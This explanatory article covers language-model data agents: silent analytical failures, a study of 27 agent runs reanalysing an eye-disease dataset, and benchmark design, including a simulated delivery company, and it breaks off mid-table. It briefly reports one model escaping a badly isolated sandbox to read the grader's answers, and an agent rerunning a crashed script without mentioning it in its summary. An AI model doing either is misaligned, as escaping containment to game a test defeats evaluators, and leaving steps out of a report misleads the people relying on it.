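# Language-model agents that prepare and analyse data on their own

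## What it means for an agent to analyse data on its own

A data agent is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text, including computer code) that works on data by writing and running code, reading each result before choosing its next step. A person supplies a dataset and a question in ordinary language, and the agent returns a cleaned table, a chart, a statistical result or a written report. According to *A Survey on Large Language Model-based Agents for Statistics and Data Science* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2024), research on such systems sped up in 2023, after GPT models proved able to write accurate code for basic analyses.

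Sun and colleagues distinguish conversational agents, which a user steers through many exchanges, from end-to-end agents, which take a single prompt and plan everything after it. An end-to-end agent analyses data fully on its own, because nobody has to look at the work between the prompt and the finished report.

### The stages of an analysis

The work a person hands to the agent is a series of stages, and a mistake in an early stage carries through to the end. For example, a school that offers after-hours tutoring might want to know whether the tutored pupils did better in the summer test, which is marked out of 50.

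The first step is to find the right data. The school keeps a register of who signed up for tutoring and a file of test scores, along with last year's version of both. Choosing between similar tables is difficult in large organisations. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees* reports that the agent's builders got better results by prompting it to spend longer comparing candidate tables before it produced anything.

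Next come cleaning and joining. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?*, divide data preparation into cleaning (putting dates and labels into one format, repairing errors, filling gaps), integration (matching records and columns across sources) and enrichment (adding labels and descriptions). Joining the school's two files on the pupil number gives this table:

| Pupil | Tutored | Score |
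|---|---|---|
| P01 | yes | 34 |
| P02 | Yes | 36 |
| P03 | yes | 38 |
| P04 | Y | 40 |
| P05 | yes | 42 |
| P06 | yes | 0 |
| P07 | no | 28 |
| P08 | no | 30 |
| P09 | No | 32 |
| P10 | no | 34 |
| P11 | no | 36 |
| P11 | no | 36 |

The labels vary in spelling. P11 changed class during the year, so the register lists that pupil twice and the join has duplicated the row. P06 has a score of 0, which means "absent on the day" according to a note stored with the test file.

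The analyst then decides which pupils to include and which of them count as tutored. P06 has no real score to compare. P04 signed up for tutoring but came to only one session, so the "tutored" column doesn't settle how to classify that pupil. Next, the analyst chooses a statistical model, either a plain comparison of two averages or one that also adjusts for last year's marks. The analyst runs the model and tests its assumptions, for instance that scores vary by a similar amount in both groups and that one pupil's score does not depend on another's. Finally, the analyst writes a report that summarises all of this in a few sentences.

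### The agent loop and the harness

A language model by itself only produces text. It can write a database query but cannot run one, as ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent* explains. To run the query, it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, limits and checks. The harness passes the model's code to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment where a mistake cannot damage other systems, and returns the output to the model. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the agent loop as the core logic connecting the user, the model and the tools the model invokes.

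A run is one complete attempt at a task, from prompt to final output. In a competent run on the school's data, the agent might start by writing a short plan, then code that loads the joined table and counts its rows. The output shows 12 rows but 11 distinct pupils, and five spellings of what should be two labels. The agent revises its plan, merges the spellings and drops the second copy of P11. It then checks the lowest and highest scores, which are 0 and 42. Since the next lowest score is 28, the agent opens the note, learns what 0 means and marks P06's score as missing. After these corrections, it computes averages of 38 for the five tutored pupils with a score and 32 for the five others. It runs a statistical test on the difference, compares the spread of the two groups and writes up the result. The log of the run contains the code, outputs, errors and decisions in order.

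Nobody could have written that sequence in advance, because each step depended on the result of the previous one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, use this point to distinguish data agents from older schedulers such as Airflow, which execute a fixed graph of tasks specified by a developer. They describe a harness as governing five functions (perception, planning, execution, verification and repair), and the agent can return to any of them as the data change.

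### The statistics in the report

The estimate is the analysis's best single figure for the quantity being studied, here the 6-mark difference between the two averages. It is uncertain because there are only ten pupils and chance alone produces some difference between any two groups. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, in this case 1.4 to 10.6 marks. If the school repeated the exercise many times with new pupils and computed an interval the same way each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference, provided the model's assumptions hold.

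The p-value measures something narrower: how often chance would produce a gap of at least 6 marks in either direction if there were no true difference between tutored and untutored pupils. Here that is about 2 times in 100, so p = 0.02. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05, but that threshold is only a convention, and 0.049 and 0.051 are practically the same evidence. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude treated 0.05 and 0.10 as sharp dividing lines when they interpreted results, an error that human researchers make too.

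Effect size measures how large a difference or association is, whether or not the result is significant. In the school, the difference is 6 marks out of 50. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, is 3.2 marks within each group, so the difference is about 1.9 standard deviations. With a million pupils, a difference of a tenth of a mark could have a tiny p-value and still be too small to matter.

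P04 shows why two careful analysts can disagree. A fork is a point in an analysis where two or more choices are defensible, and the pupil who came once is a fork with three branches:

| Treatment of P04 | Difference in marks | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Count as tutored | 6.0 | 0.02 |
| Leave out | 5.5 | 0.04 |
| Count as untutored | 4.2 | 0.15 |

A specification is one complete path through the forks, and it gives one estimate. None of these three contains an error, yet a reader who sees only the last would probably conclude that the evidence for tutoring is weak. Statisticians speak of "forking paths", and *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis* (2024) applied the phrase to language models that take a broad request and settle the details themselves. Whatever is done about P04, the 6 marks measure an association, because families chose whether to sign up for tutoring, and the tutored pupils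 may have been stronger or more motivated to begin with. Concluding that tutoring raised the scores needs further argument.

### Levels of autonomy

Products called "data agents" vary a great deal in how much of the chain a person hands over to them. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-level scale, modelled on the one that engineers use for self-driving cars, which covers database administration and data preparation as well as analysis. In the table, a "pipeline" is the sequence of operations that leads from raw data to result.

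| Level | What the person does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | All of the work | Nothing |
| L1, assistance | Asks questions, then runs, checks and combines whatever comes back | Answers one prompt at a time with text or code, without touching the data |
| L2, partial autonomy | Designs and manages the pipeline | Carries out particular procedures within it, using tools and adjusting to results |
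| L3, conditional autonomy | Sets the goal and supervises, reviewing plans and outcomes | Designs the whole pipeline and runs it |
| L4, high autonomy | Looks on, without instructing or supervising | Watches the data continuously, finds problems worth investigating and deals with them |
| L5, full autonomy | Has no necessary role | Invents new methods where existing ones fall short |

*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the scale, places many recent systems at L2. It calls a smaller group that plans some of its own pipelines "Proto-L3", including Google's BigQuery agent and Snowflake's Cortex, and finds that no system has fully reached L3. Luo and colleagues (2026) report the same gap and call L4 and L5 speculative. Their reasons include that current systems rely on predefined operations and reason poorly about how one error leads to another.

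Part of the shortfall, though, comes from how many tasks L3 covers. A full L3 agent would also have to tune database settings and diagnose slow queries, which the school doesn't need. On the narrower job of answering one question from one dataset, the best systems of 2026 already work much as the L3 row describes. An agent that writes its own Python isn't limited to ready-made operations, and it chooses the pipeline itself. OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* describes a system that carries out the whole analysis: it works out what the question means, explores the data, runs queries and brings the findings together.

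In the L3 row, only the person's role is in doubt. Luo and colleagues assume a supervisor who reviews both the plan and the outcome, but a user who sends one prompt and reads the report reviews only the outcome.

### Silent failure

Analysts seldom have a known answer to test their results against. A misspelled function name stops a program with an error, and a programmer can catch a faulty sorting routine by testing it on a list whose correct order is known. But a school that analyses how much better its tutored pupils did needs the analysis because it doesn't already know the answer.

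Suppose the agent merges the labels and drops the duplicate row but never opens the note about absences, so P06's 0 stays in the data as a score. The code runs without a warning. The average for tutored pupils falls from 38 to 31.7, the difference falls from 6 marks to minus 0.3, and the p-value is 0.96. The agent reports that tutored pupils did no better than the rest. An average of 31.7 is unremarkable for a test with 50 marks, and the agent's sentence gives a reader no reason to check the result.

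This is a silent failure, meaning a run that ends without an error message but gives a wrong or incomplete result. Anyone who noticed the lowest score of 0 in the log would realise something was wrong. A reader of the report might too, if it included the confidence interval, which now runs from minus 16.7 to 16.0. That is strangely wide for pupils whose scores otherwise lie between 28 and 42, but a head teacher is unlikely to notice it.

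The loop gives less protection here than it seems to. In OpenAI's example of its agent correcting itself, a wrong join or filter makes a query return zero rows, and the agent investigates and tries again. An empty table is an obvious sign of an error, but an average of 31.7 is not, so the agent has no cue to investigate.

When an agent's run goes wrong, it often fails silently. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 tasks from three collections of data-analysis problems. The agent scored zero on 580 tasks. In 405 of those (69.8%, or 38% of all tasks), it delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and a stronger model might fail less often. The most common fault was using the wrong data or the wrong part of it.

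Some of the faults were simple mistakes in joining tables. One task in the same study required two top-five rankings side by side. The agent combined the two tables without specifying how their rows matched, so the software paired every row with every other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. In another case, an inner join, which keeps only records with a match in both tables, dropped a whole year of data.

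Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, give a business example: which region had the highest average revenue per active customer last quarter, leaving out trial accounts? A query could add up total revenue, keep the trial accounts in, or group by sales office instead of the customer's region, and still return the name of a region. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write database queries for 100 questions. When it wrote the query directly, 84% of the queries ran and 20% gave the right answer. The model had no loop in which to revise its work, so the 20% is a poor guide to what an agent would score, but the gap shows that successful execution is weak evidence of a right answer.

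Of the 20 right answers, 11 came from queries that failed a check of the computation itself, for example because a wrong filter or grouping happened not to change the result. The check compared each query with a single reference query, so it may have failed some that were unusual but sound. Still, a missing filter that doesn't affect the result now can make it wrong when the database changes.

A failure can also begin outside the analysis. According to *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), a data service sometimes returns a result that looks successful but does not answer the request, and agents tend to give a number anyway. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed a personal-assistant system of about 40 scheduled jobs and found a worse variant, which it calls "fail-plausible", in which the language model turned a real error into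 fluent, believable text for the user. Silent incidents in that system lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, despite its 4,286 automated tests.

Data analysis differs from programming only in degree. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) documents silent failures in coding agents, where the agent misreads a request and delivers a working fix for the wrong problem. When a model failed a task in this way on five runs, the five wrong fixes were nearly identical, and all the models failed eight tasks on every run. If the same holds for data analysis, getting "no difference" from five runs of the school's analysis would be weak evidence that the answer is right, since all five could have mistaken the 0 for a score.

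### What running code adds

Mathematica, an American policy research organisation, measured how much a model gains from working on the data directly. *Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) reports the test, which used 35 questions about individual records from the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. Some questions were about population figures and others about causal effects. Each had a validated answer as its reference result, which is the result a test compares with the agent's output.

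Survey weights make such records harder to handle than the school's table. One respondent may represent 40 residents and another 200, so an analyst who counts rows gets a plausible but wrong number.

In one condition, the models had no data and could not run code, so they could only reason. In the other, they wrote Python, ran it on the records and refined it. In a companion article, also called *Trusting your LLM*, Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) say the errors from reasoning alone were often large enough to change a decision maker's conclusions. Accuracy rose sharply once the models could run code. With code, ChatGPT 5.1, a model from late 2025, answered every causal question correctly but got some population figures wrong.

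That comparison slightly overstates the benefit of running code. The reasoning condition was bound to go badly because no one can work out a weighted population count without the data, so the gap reflects the combined effect of having the data and being able to run code. Mathematica treats the reasoning condition mainly as a check on whether models had already absorbed the answers in training.

A model can have the numbers and still reach a wrong conclusion by relying on what the words suggest. In an example from *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a model given identical data inferred that a drink was good for health when it was labelled "HealthPlus" and bad for health when it was labelled "UltraSugar". Models in that study did substantially better on every kind of task when they could use code.

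Mathematica found that models still made mistakes when they had both data and code. Accuracy on the descriptive questions ranged from 75% to 92% depending on the model, and it varied even more on the causal ones. Some of the errors came from poor documentation, as poorly labelled variables and ambiguous descriptions lowered the performance of every model. Without documentation such as the school's note about absences, neither a person nor an agent could tell from the table whether P06 missed the test or sat it and scored zero.

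## A clinical study analysed 27 times

Poor documentation caused some of the errors in Mathematica's test. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital avoided this problem by giving an agent clean data and a dictionary explaining every column. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports 27 runs on data from a published study and shows at which stages the errors occurred.

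The original study, *Insights From Survival Analyses During 12 Years* (Fu, Keenan and colleagues, 2020), examined 7,802 eyes with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage the centre of the retina. The patients received regular injections of a drug that holds back the growth of those vessels, and the clinic scored their vision by how many letters they could read on a standard chart. The researchers measured how long an eye took to reach 70 letters, how long it stayed at that level, and how long it took to decline to 35 letters or fewer. They published their data, which cover 118,255 clinic visits, and their analysis script in the statistical language R, so Wu and colleagues could compare each run with a reference result.

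### The prompts and the modes

The researchers used three prompts, each leaving the agent less to decide than the last. In nine runs, the agent received only the data and the dictionary and had to propose two research questions. In another nine, it received definitions of the three outcomes, taken from the published abstract, and had to write an analysis plan and carry it out. In the remaining nine, the researchers supplied a plan drawn from the original paper's methods section, and the agent only had to carry it out.

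The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, in three modes. In Chat mode, the model holds an ordinary conversation and does not run scripts on its own. In Code mode, it writes files and runs R or Python on the user's computer. Cowork mode gives it the most freedom, including the choice of programming language and analytical strategy. The researchers ran each combination of prompt and mode three times, in separate sessions, between February and July 2026. Anthropic has released stronger models since then, which may make fewer of the same mistakes.

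Eighteen of the 27 runs included a statistical analysis, and 17 of those finished. One Cowork run produced no output, a failure that was easy to notice.

### Survival curves, hazard ratios and concordance

Some patients stop attending a clinic before their vision reaches 70 letters, so nobody knows how long they would have taken to reach it. Leaving them out would distort the average. Survival analysis deals with this by including each eye's data for as long as the clinic followed it.

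A Kaplan-Meier curve shows the share of eyes that have not yet had the event at each point in time. Suppose that two of ten eyes reach 70 letters at six months, so the curve falls to 80%. Two other patients then stop attending. At twelve months, three of the six remaining eyes reach 70 letters, so the curve falls by half, from 80% to 40%. As Lira, Antunes-Foschini and Rocha (2020) explain in *Survival analysis (Kaplan-Meier curves)*, the median is the time by which half of the participants have had the event, which is twelve months in this example.

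A Cox model estimates how a characteristic, such as vision at the start of treatment, changes the rate at which the event happens. In the simplest Cox model, the rate at time t is h₀(t) × exp(βx). The term h₀(t) is a baseline rate that may rise and fall over time, x is the starting vision, and the software estimates β from the data. Each additional variable, such as age, adds a term inside the brackets.

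The hazard ratio compares the rates of two eyes that differ in x by a stated amount. Fu and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 1.43 for reaching 70 letters for each additional five letters at the start, so an eye that started five letters ahead of an otherwise similar one reached 70 letters at a 43% higher rate.

Concordance is the share of pairs of eyes for which the model correctly predicts which eye will reach 70 letters sooner. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ordering 1. The reference analysis scored 0.749.

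### Questions and plans

The agent's research questions were sensible but not very original. Two graders scored the 18 questions from 1 to 5, giving averages of 4.2 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty. Six of the questions concerned one prominent column, which records whether a patient completed the initial course of injections on time. The more original questions tended to be harder to answer from this dataset. For example, explaining differences in outcome between ethnic groups would have required information on patients' social and economic circumstances that the dataset lacked.

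In all nine of its plans, the agent chose Kaplan-Meier curves and a Cox model, as the original team had, and named the main variables. It also proposed reasonable extensions, such as a method that allows for patients who stop treatment before their sight declines. The most precise plan, from a Chat run, specified that the Cox model should include starting vision in steps of five letters and leave out the number of injections. The three Code plans were nearly identical, and all were vague on both points.

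### What the analyses returned

The Kaplan-Meier medians barely differed between runs. The agent put the time to reach 70 letters at 2.03 to 2.04 years, the time spent at that level at 0.54 years, and the time to decline to 35 letters at 8.65 to 8.66 years.

Wu and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that the agent may be dependable on such estimates. The agent's medians match the published ones for reaching 70 letters (2.0 years) and for declining to 35 (8.7 years). But the published median for staying at 70 letters or better is 1.1 years, twice the agent's figure, and the main text of the 2026 paper does not explain the gap. The two analyses may have defined the end of good vision differently. If so, 17 runs agreed to within a hundredth of a year but estimated a slightly different quantity from the published one.

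The Cox models varied much more. The table shows their results for the time to reach 70 letters. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Runs | Eyes included | Hazard ratio for starting vision | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference analysis | 5,978 | 1.434 per five letters | 0.749 |
| **Agent's own plan** | | | |
| Chat 1 | 5,794 | none (script crashed) | 0.700 after a rerun |
| Chat 2 and 3, Code 1, 2 and 3 | 5,794 | 1.075 per letter | 0.749 |
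| Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.427 | – |
| Cowork 2 | 5,978 | 1.329 | 0.668 |
| Cowork 3 | 5,794 | 1.427 | – |
| **Supplied plan** | | | |
| Chat 3, Code 2 and 3, Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.430 to 1.436 | 0.753 (Code 2 only) |
| Chat 1 and 2, Code 1 | 5,978 | 1.219 to 1.264 | – |
| Cowork 2 | 5,809 | 1.261 | 0.867 |
| Cowork 3 | no output | no output | no output |

### The 184 missing eyes

When the agent worked from its own plan, all the Chat and Code runs and one Cowork run analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. Wu and colleagues traced the missing 184 eyes to a strict inequality in the code that selected eyes for analysis.

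A strict inequality excludes cases that lie exactly on a limit. In the school from the previous section, suppose an analyst wants the untutored pupils who scored 30 marks or fewer. The condition "score <= 30" selects P07, with 28 marks, and P08, with 30, but "score < 30" selects only P07. Both conditions run without an error, and a reader who sees only the number of pupils selected can't tell which the analyst used.

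The missing eyes made up 3% of the group, and their absence hardly affected the main results. The median time to reach 70 letters stayed the same, and the one Cowork run that lost them still had a hazard ratio of 1.427, close to the reference. The same mistake would affect the results more in a dataset where many cases lie on the limit, as often happens when people record ages or doses in round numbers.

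It is also debatable whether this was an error. The prompt defined the outcomes but did not spell out how to treat eyes on the boundary, so the agent had to choose. That makes it closer to a fork, one that the agent settled with a single character of code. Once the supplied plan stated who was eligible, seven of the eight runs that finished selected exactly 5,978 eyes. (The paper's text credits all eight with the right number, but its table gives 5,809 for one Cowork run.)

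### One letter or five

Five runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 for starting vision, which describes the same association as the reference value of 1.434 but in different units. The agent calculated the ratio per letter, whereas eye specialists conventionally use steps of five letters, or one line on the chart.

Hazard ratios multiply, so the ratio for five letters is the ratio for one letter raised to the fifth power, or 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44. Adding 7.5% five times would give 1.375, which is too low because the increases compound.

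The agent's calculation was correct, and its summaries copied the number accurately. But a doctor who assumed the usual unit would conclude that an extra line of vision raises the rate of reaching 70 letters by 7.5%, when the model's estimate is 44%. If the report states the unit, a specialist can easily spot this problem, unlike that of the missing eyes.

### The injection count

The supplied plan required the agent to leave the number of injections out of the Cox formula and included the reason. It also required dividing the patients' follow-up into intervals. Wu and colleagues report that every run that did this still included the number of injections in the formula.

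A count of injections grows with time, so it partly reflects the waiting time that this kind of model is meant to explain. An eye that takes three years to reach 70 letters has had much more time for injections than one that takes three months. Including the count can therefore distort the estimates for other variables. In four of the eight runs that finished, the hazard ratio for starting vision was between 1.22 and 1.26, reducing the advantage per five letters from 43% to 22–26%. In the other four, the ratio stayed close to the reference.

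Wu and colleagues suggest that language models are more reliable at reproducing a structure described in a plan than at following an instruction to leave something out. Because the plan was correct, they recommend checking the formula in the code line by line.

The agent clearly departed from the plan it received, but it is less certain how wrong the lower hazard ratios are, because the 2026 paper leaves some doubt about what the correct model was. The published abstract by Fu and colleagues lists the number of injections among the predictive features, with a hazard ratio of 1.12, so at least one of their models must have included it. A note to the 2026 paper's table of runs also describes the number of injections as a required variable that the agent failed to treat as changing over time.

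### A better score from a worse analysis

To include a variable that changes over time, an analyst splits each eye's follow-up into intervals and gives each interval its own row. For instance, an eye whose injection count changes four times might take up five rows. Adding more such variables means more rows per individual, according to UCLA OARC's statistics tutorial *r applied longitudinal data analysis ch 15*.

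The reference analysis had 35,949 rows. In one Cowork run with the supplied plan, the agent used Python instead of R and split the same follow-up into 83,088 rows. Concordance rose from 0.749 to 0.867.

The model had not become any better at ranking eyes. The score can rise this way if the software compares rows instead of eyes. An eye whose record is split into 20 intervals then enters the comparison 20 times, and many of the extra pairs are easy to order. Wu and colleagues attribute the inflated score to the excess intervals and say the fault could not have been found from the model's output alone. Checking the number of rows in the log could have revealed it.

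This error is harder to catch than one that makes a result look poor. An analyst who gets a concordance of 0.55 will probably recheck the code, but 0.867 looks like a success.

### Good plans and identical mistakes

The two best plans led to two of the worst analyses. The precise Chat plan specified vision as a number in steps of five letters, but the script treated it as categories and crashed. The agent then reran a corrected version without mentioning this in its summary. The most detailed Cowork plan excluded the injection count, but the code included it, and the run ended with a hazard ratio of 1.329 and a concordance of 0.668. Another Cowork run had the vaguest plan but selected the right 5,978 eyes and estimated a hazard ratio of 1.427.

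The results show that code may not follow a plan even when the plan is good, but nine plans are too few to show that detailed planning makes the code worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that language models produce prose and code by functionally distinct processes, though they also mention limits on how much text a model can consider at once. The experiment tested neither explanation.

This is a problem for the supervisor at Luo and colleagues' L3, who reviews the agent's plan and its outcome. In the Cowork run with the split intervals, the plan was sound because the researchers had written it, and the concordance looked excellent, but the code that carried out the plan was faulty.

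Repeating the analysis would not have helped much either. All three Code runs based on the agent's own plan returned the same number of eyes, hazard ratio and concordance. Seven of the nine runs based on such plans selected 5,794 eyes, so choosing the majority result would have discarded the two that matched the reference.

Agreement is good evidence only when the analysts' mistakes are independent. If six people worked separately and each had a one-in-five chance of writing the strict inequality, all six would do so about once in 16,000 attempts. Six runs of one model are not independent, because they share the same training and so tend to make the same choice wherever the instructions leave a gap. The coding agents described in the previous section also produced nearly identical wrong fixes. Repeated runs can also differ widely, as 150 agents given the same market data did, and then the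 user at least learns that the answer depends on something that varied between runs.

The evidence suggests that the agent calculated its results instead of recalling the published ones. When the researchers asked the model about the original study in separate sessions without the data files, it produced the published figures of 5,978 eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.43, possibly with the help of a web search. It could not reproduce the dataset's column names or the original code. In the actual runs, it reported 5,794 eyes and, in one case, a hazard ratio of 1.329, with no sign that it had compared them with the published values.

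### Faults in the reference result

The original analysis also had weaknesses. A Cox model assumes that a hazard ratio stays constant throughout the follow-up, which is why β in the formula does not depend on time. Wu and colleagues tested the reference models and found that several important variables, including starting vision, violated this assumption. Good starting vision may, for example, have a strong effect in the first months and a weaker one later. The figure of 1.43 would then be a kind of average over the whole period, and an agent that matches it would reproduce that simplification.

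They also found that the original code ignored clustering by patient. A person's two eyes tend to have similar outcomes, so treating them as unrelated makes an estimate look more certain than it is. *Five-year outcomes of selective laser trabeculoplasty*, a study of a laser treatment for high eye pressure, adjusted its Cox model for this reason. The criticism seems to matter less for the study by Fu and colleagues, who included only the first-treated eye and report 7,802 patients and 7,802 eyes, which implies one eye each.

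The public data also differ from the data the original team used. According to R Documentation's *Twelve years neovascular AMD survival data*, the released file gives age in bands such as 70–79, rather than exact ages, to protect patients' identities. One agent's summary lost marks for reporting no significant effect of age on reaching 70 letters, contrary to the published paper. The coarser age data may partly explain the discrepancy.

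Three of the 2026 paper's five authors also worked on the original study, so they were well placed to judge what its code was meant to do, and they disclosed its faults. Even so, scoring an agent by its closeness to a flawed analysis rewards it for repeating the flaws. If an agent had noticed the broken assumption and fitted a better model, its result would have moved away from 1.434 and could have looked worse.

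### Asking for diagnostics

No run did that in the main experiment. In one run, the agent's written plan mentioned the assumption of constant hazard ratios, but the agent never tested it. No run checked whether any variables overlapped so much that the model could not separate their effects.

The researchers then repeated the analyses with an explicit instruction to run diagnostic tests and resolve any violations. The agent ran the tests in 17 of 18 runs. (The paper gives this figure for the check on overlapping variables in one place and for the test of constant hazard ratios in another.)

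Wu and colleagues conclude that the agent can carry out such checks but lacks the insight to start them unprompted. A simpler reading is that it did what it was asked to do. The human analysts' published script had not dealt with the broken assumption either. Either way, adding the instruction takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile, but it would not have caught most of the errors described above. A test of constant hazard ratios can't recover 184 eyes that the code has already removed, and it doesn't show whether the injection count belongs in the model.

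### The written summaries

A clinician rated the 17 summaries on their interpretation of the results, their clinical implications and their agreement with the published paper. Eight were satisfactory on all three criteria, seven had minor issues, and two contained errors that could matter to patients.

One of those two, from the run with the split intervals, stated that better starting vision was "paradoxically associated" with a shorter time at 70 letters or above. The agent had noticed that the result was odd, but it presented it as a finding when a fault in its code had produced it.

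The other concluded that the drug aflibercept was better than ranibizumab at bringing eyes to 70 letters, although the published study found no such difference. Comparing these drugs requires particular care because the hospital only began using aflibercept in October 2013. Eyes given aflibercept were therefore treated in a later period, and other changes in care could account for part of any difference.

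A run could produce a good summary even when its analysis did not match the reference. Three of the eight fully satisfactory summaries came from runs that had lost the 184 eyes. Conversely, the run that wrongly favoured aflibercept had estimated the hazard ratio for starting vision almost exactly.

### Limits of the test

The study tested one model on one dataset, with three runs for each combination of prompt and mode, so its error rates are rough. The modes offered different tools, which makes it hard to say why Cowork varied more than Code. The recurring errors are better established, because the researchers found the lines of code that caused them. A researcher with six years' experience of clinical data analysis reviewed the scripts of runs that differed from the reference, and the person who did the original analysis confirmed the findings.

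Wu and colleagues warn that checking the code line by line uses up much of the time the agent saves, and that novices, who have the most to gain from an automatic statistician, are the least able to do it. They also used a reference result to decide which scripts to inspect, but an analyst with a new question has no such result. The agent had an unusually easy start because people had already cleaned the data by hand.

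## A simulated company with 7.5 billion rows of records

Wu and colleagues could mark each run only because someone had already analysed the same data, and that earlier analysis had faults. Company records raise the same problem on a larger scale. A delivery company doesn't have a complete list of the customers who have defrauded it, so it can't check whether an agent's list of suspects is right.

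Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) invented a company for *Argo-Bench*. Their software simulates a year of food delivery in New York City, so they have a record of every order and every theft. They gave 14 language models 210 tasks on the company's data, and the best model solved about a third.

All five researchers work for TextQL, a company that sells data agents. They tested other companies' models, but TextQL benefits if buyers believe that a model alone is not enough. Outsiders can check part of the result because the tasks and one version of the simulated data are public, though the simulator and grading code are not. Some sellers publish less. OpenAI launched a data agent for businesses in September 2026 without a benchmark, the same week that its rival Databricks released one, as Kerner reported in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark* (2026).

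### Reference answers written by people

Most earlier tests compare an agent's output with an answer that a person prepared. Spider 2.0-Snow, for example, has 547 questions about 152 databases, and the agent answers each by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. According to Tomitsuka and colleagues, the best score rose from 23.8% at the benchmark's release to 96.7% in September 2026.

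Many of the reference answers behind this apparent near-mastery were wrong. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, examined the 121 reference queries that were publicly available in August 2025. An AI reviewer flagged suspicious cases and human experts made the final decisions, finding faults in 62.8% of the queries. One question asks for the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The reference query swaps the two numbers and so looks for weather in northern Ukraine, which means that an agent using the correct order would not have matched the reference answer.

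The faults include ambiguous questions. The benchmark's maintainers revised the queries in October 2025, so the audit doesn't show how many faults remained when an agent reached 96.7%. The score is also hard to interpret because XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* website has offered the reference answers for self-testing since December 2024. A team can adjust its agent until it reproduces those answers, including any that are wrong.

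Faulty answers can also change which agent looks best. Jin and Zhu corrected 100 questions from BIRD, another popular SQL benchmark, and retested 16 agents. One called CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

Low scores can also mislead when they are out of date. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) cites two early benchmarks as evidence that agents remain unreliable. The best agents solved 34.1% of the tasks in DSBench, which come from data-science competitions, and 32.4% of those in ScienceAgentBench, which come from published papers. Those agents ran on models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what agents can do in late 2026.

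### A complete record of what happened

The simulated company handles 81 million orders in 2024 from 3.4 million active customers. Its restaurants and street addresses are real, but its customers and couriers are fictional. Other public data supply realistic patterns, such as how long a taxi takes to cross the city at a given hour. Real delivery apps must report their fees, customer spending and courier pay to the city. The simulation's figures per delivery came within 5% of the reported ones in 13 of 16 quarterly comparisons. Tomitsuka and colleagues also added fraud that real platforms face, such as couriers stealing orders.

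The simulator stores the full truth, including which couriers are thieves. It exports a data warehouse, a large database for analysis, containing only what the company's analysts would see. Its 235 tables hold 7.5 billion rows in the format of Oracle E-Business Suite, software that large companies use to manage orders and accounts. The agent can read only the warehouse, and the grading program checks the agent's conclusions against the full truth.

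A real company has only the records in its data warehouse, which don't label undetected fraud or show what a rejected plan would have earned.

The method depends on the agent not having access to the correct answers. In an early round of testing, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke out of a badly isolated sandbox in three runs, found the grading program and submitted the answer it read there. The researchers discarded that round and isolated the sandbox properly.

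Simulation doesn't remove all human error from the grading. Researchers know what happened in the simulated company, but a person still has to decide which facts answer each question. In a task about couriers working under false identities, the original answer key included couriers whom the platform had already deactivated, so agents lost marks for sensibly leaving them out. The researchers could trace the mistake, correct the key and regrade every run.

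### Scoring a decision by what it costs

The agent enters its decisions through a Python library that simulates the company's internal tools. It can ban accounts, move budgets, submit forecasts or publish the tables that a dashboard uses, and the grading program calculates the consequences.

In one task, some couriers secretly collude with regular customers, who claim refunds for orders that did arrive. The agent has to find and deactivate the colluding couriers and close the customers' accounts. There are 243 guilty couriers and 32,228 innocent ones. A guilty courier who keeps working costs the company about $140 in refunds. Deactivating an innocent one typically costs about $384 in lost earnings, and every deactivation also costs $2 to review.

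The grading program adds up these costs to get a total, C. The score is 100 × (1 − C/C₀), with a minimum of zero, where C₀ is the cost of the cheaper of two policies that need no analysis, banning nobody or banning everybody. Banning nobody costs $34,077 and banning everybody would cost millions, so C₀ is $34,077.

Suppose an agent catches 242 of the 243 guilty couriers, misses one and bans one innocent courier. The cost is 242 × $2 for the correct bans, $140 for the missed courier and $386 for the innocent one, or $1,010 in total, which gives a score of 97. If the agent catches all 243 but also bans 90 innocent couriers, the cost is about $35,200 and the score is zero, because banning nobody would have cost less.

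### The results

The table shows four of the strongest models, the best model with publicly downloadable weights (Kimi K3), and the weakest model in the test. A model solves a task if it scores at least 95 out of 100.

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean score | Forecasting | Fraud | Dashboards | Model cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8% | 59.5 | 35.3 | 66.1 | 84.6 | $4.71 |
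| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.6% | 51.8 | 34.6 | 62.5 | 54.1 | $3.74 |
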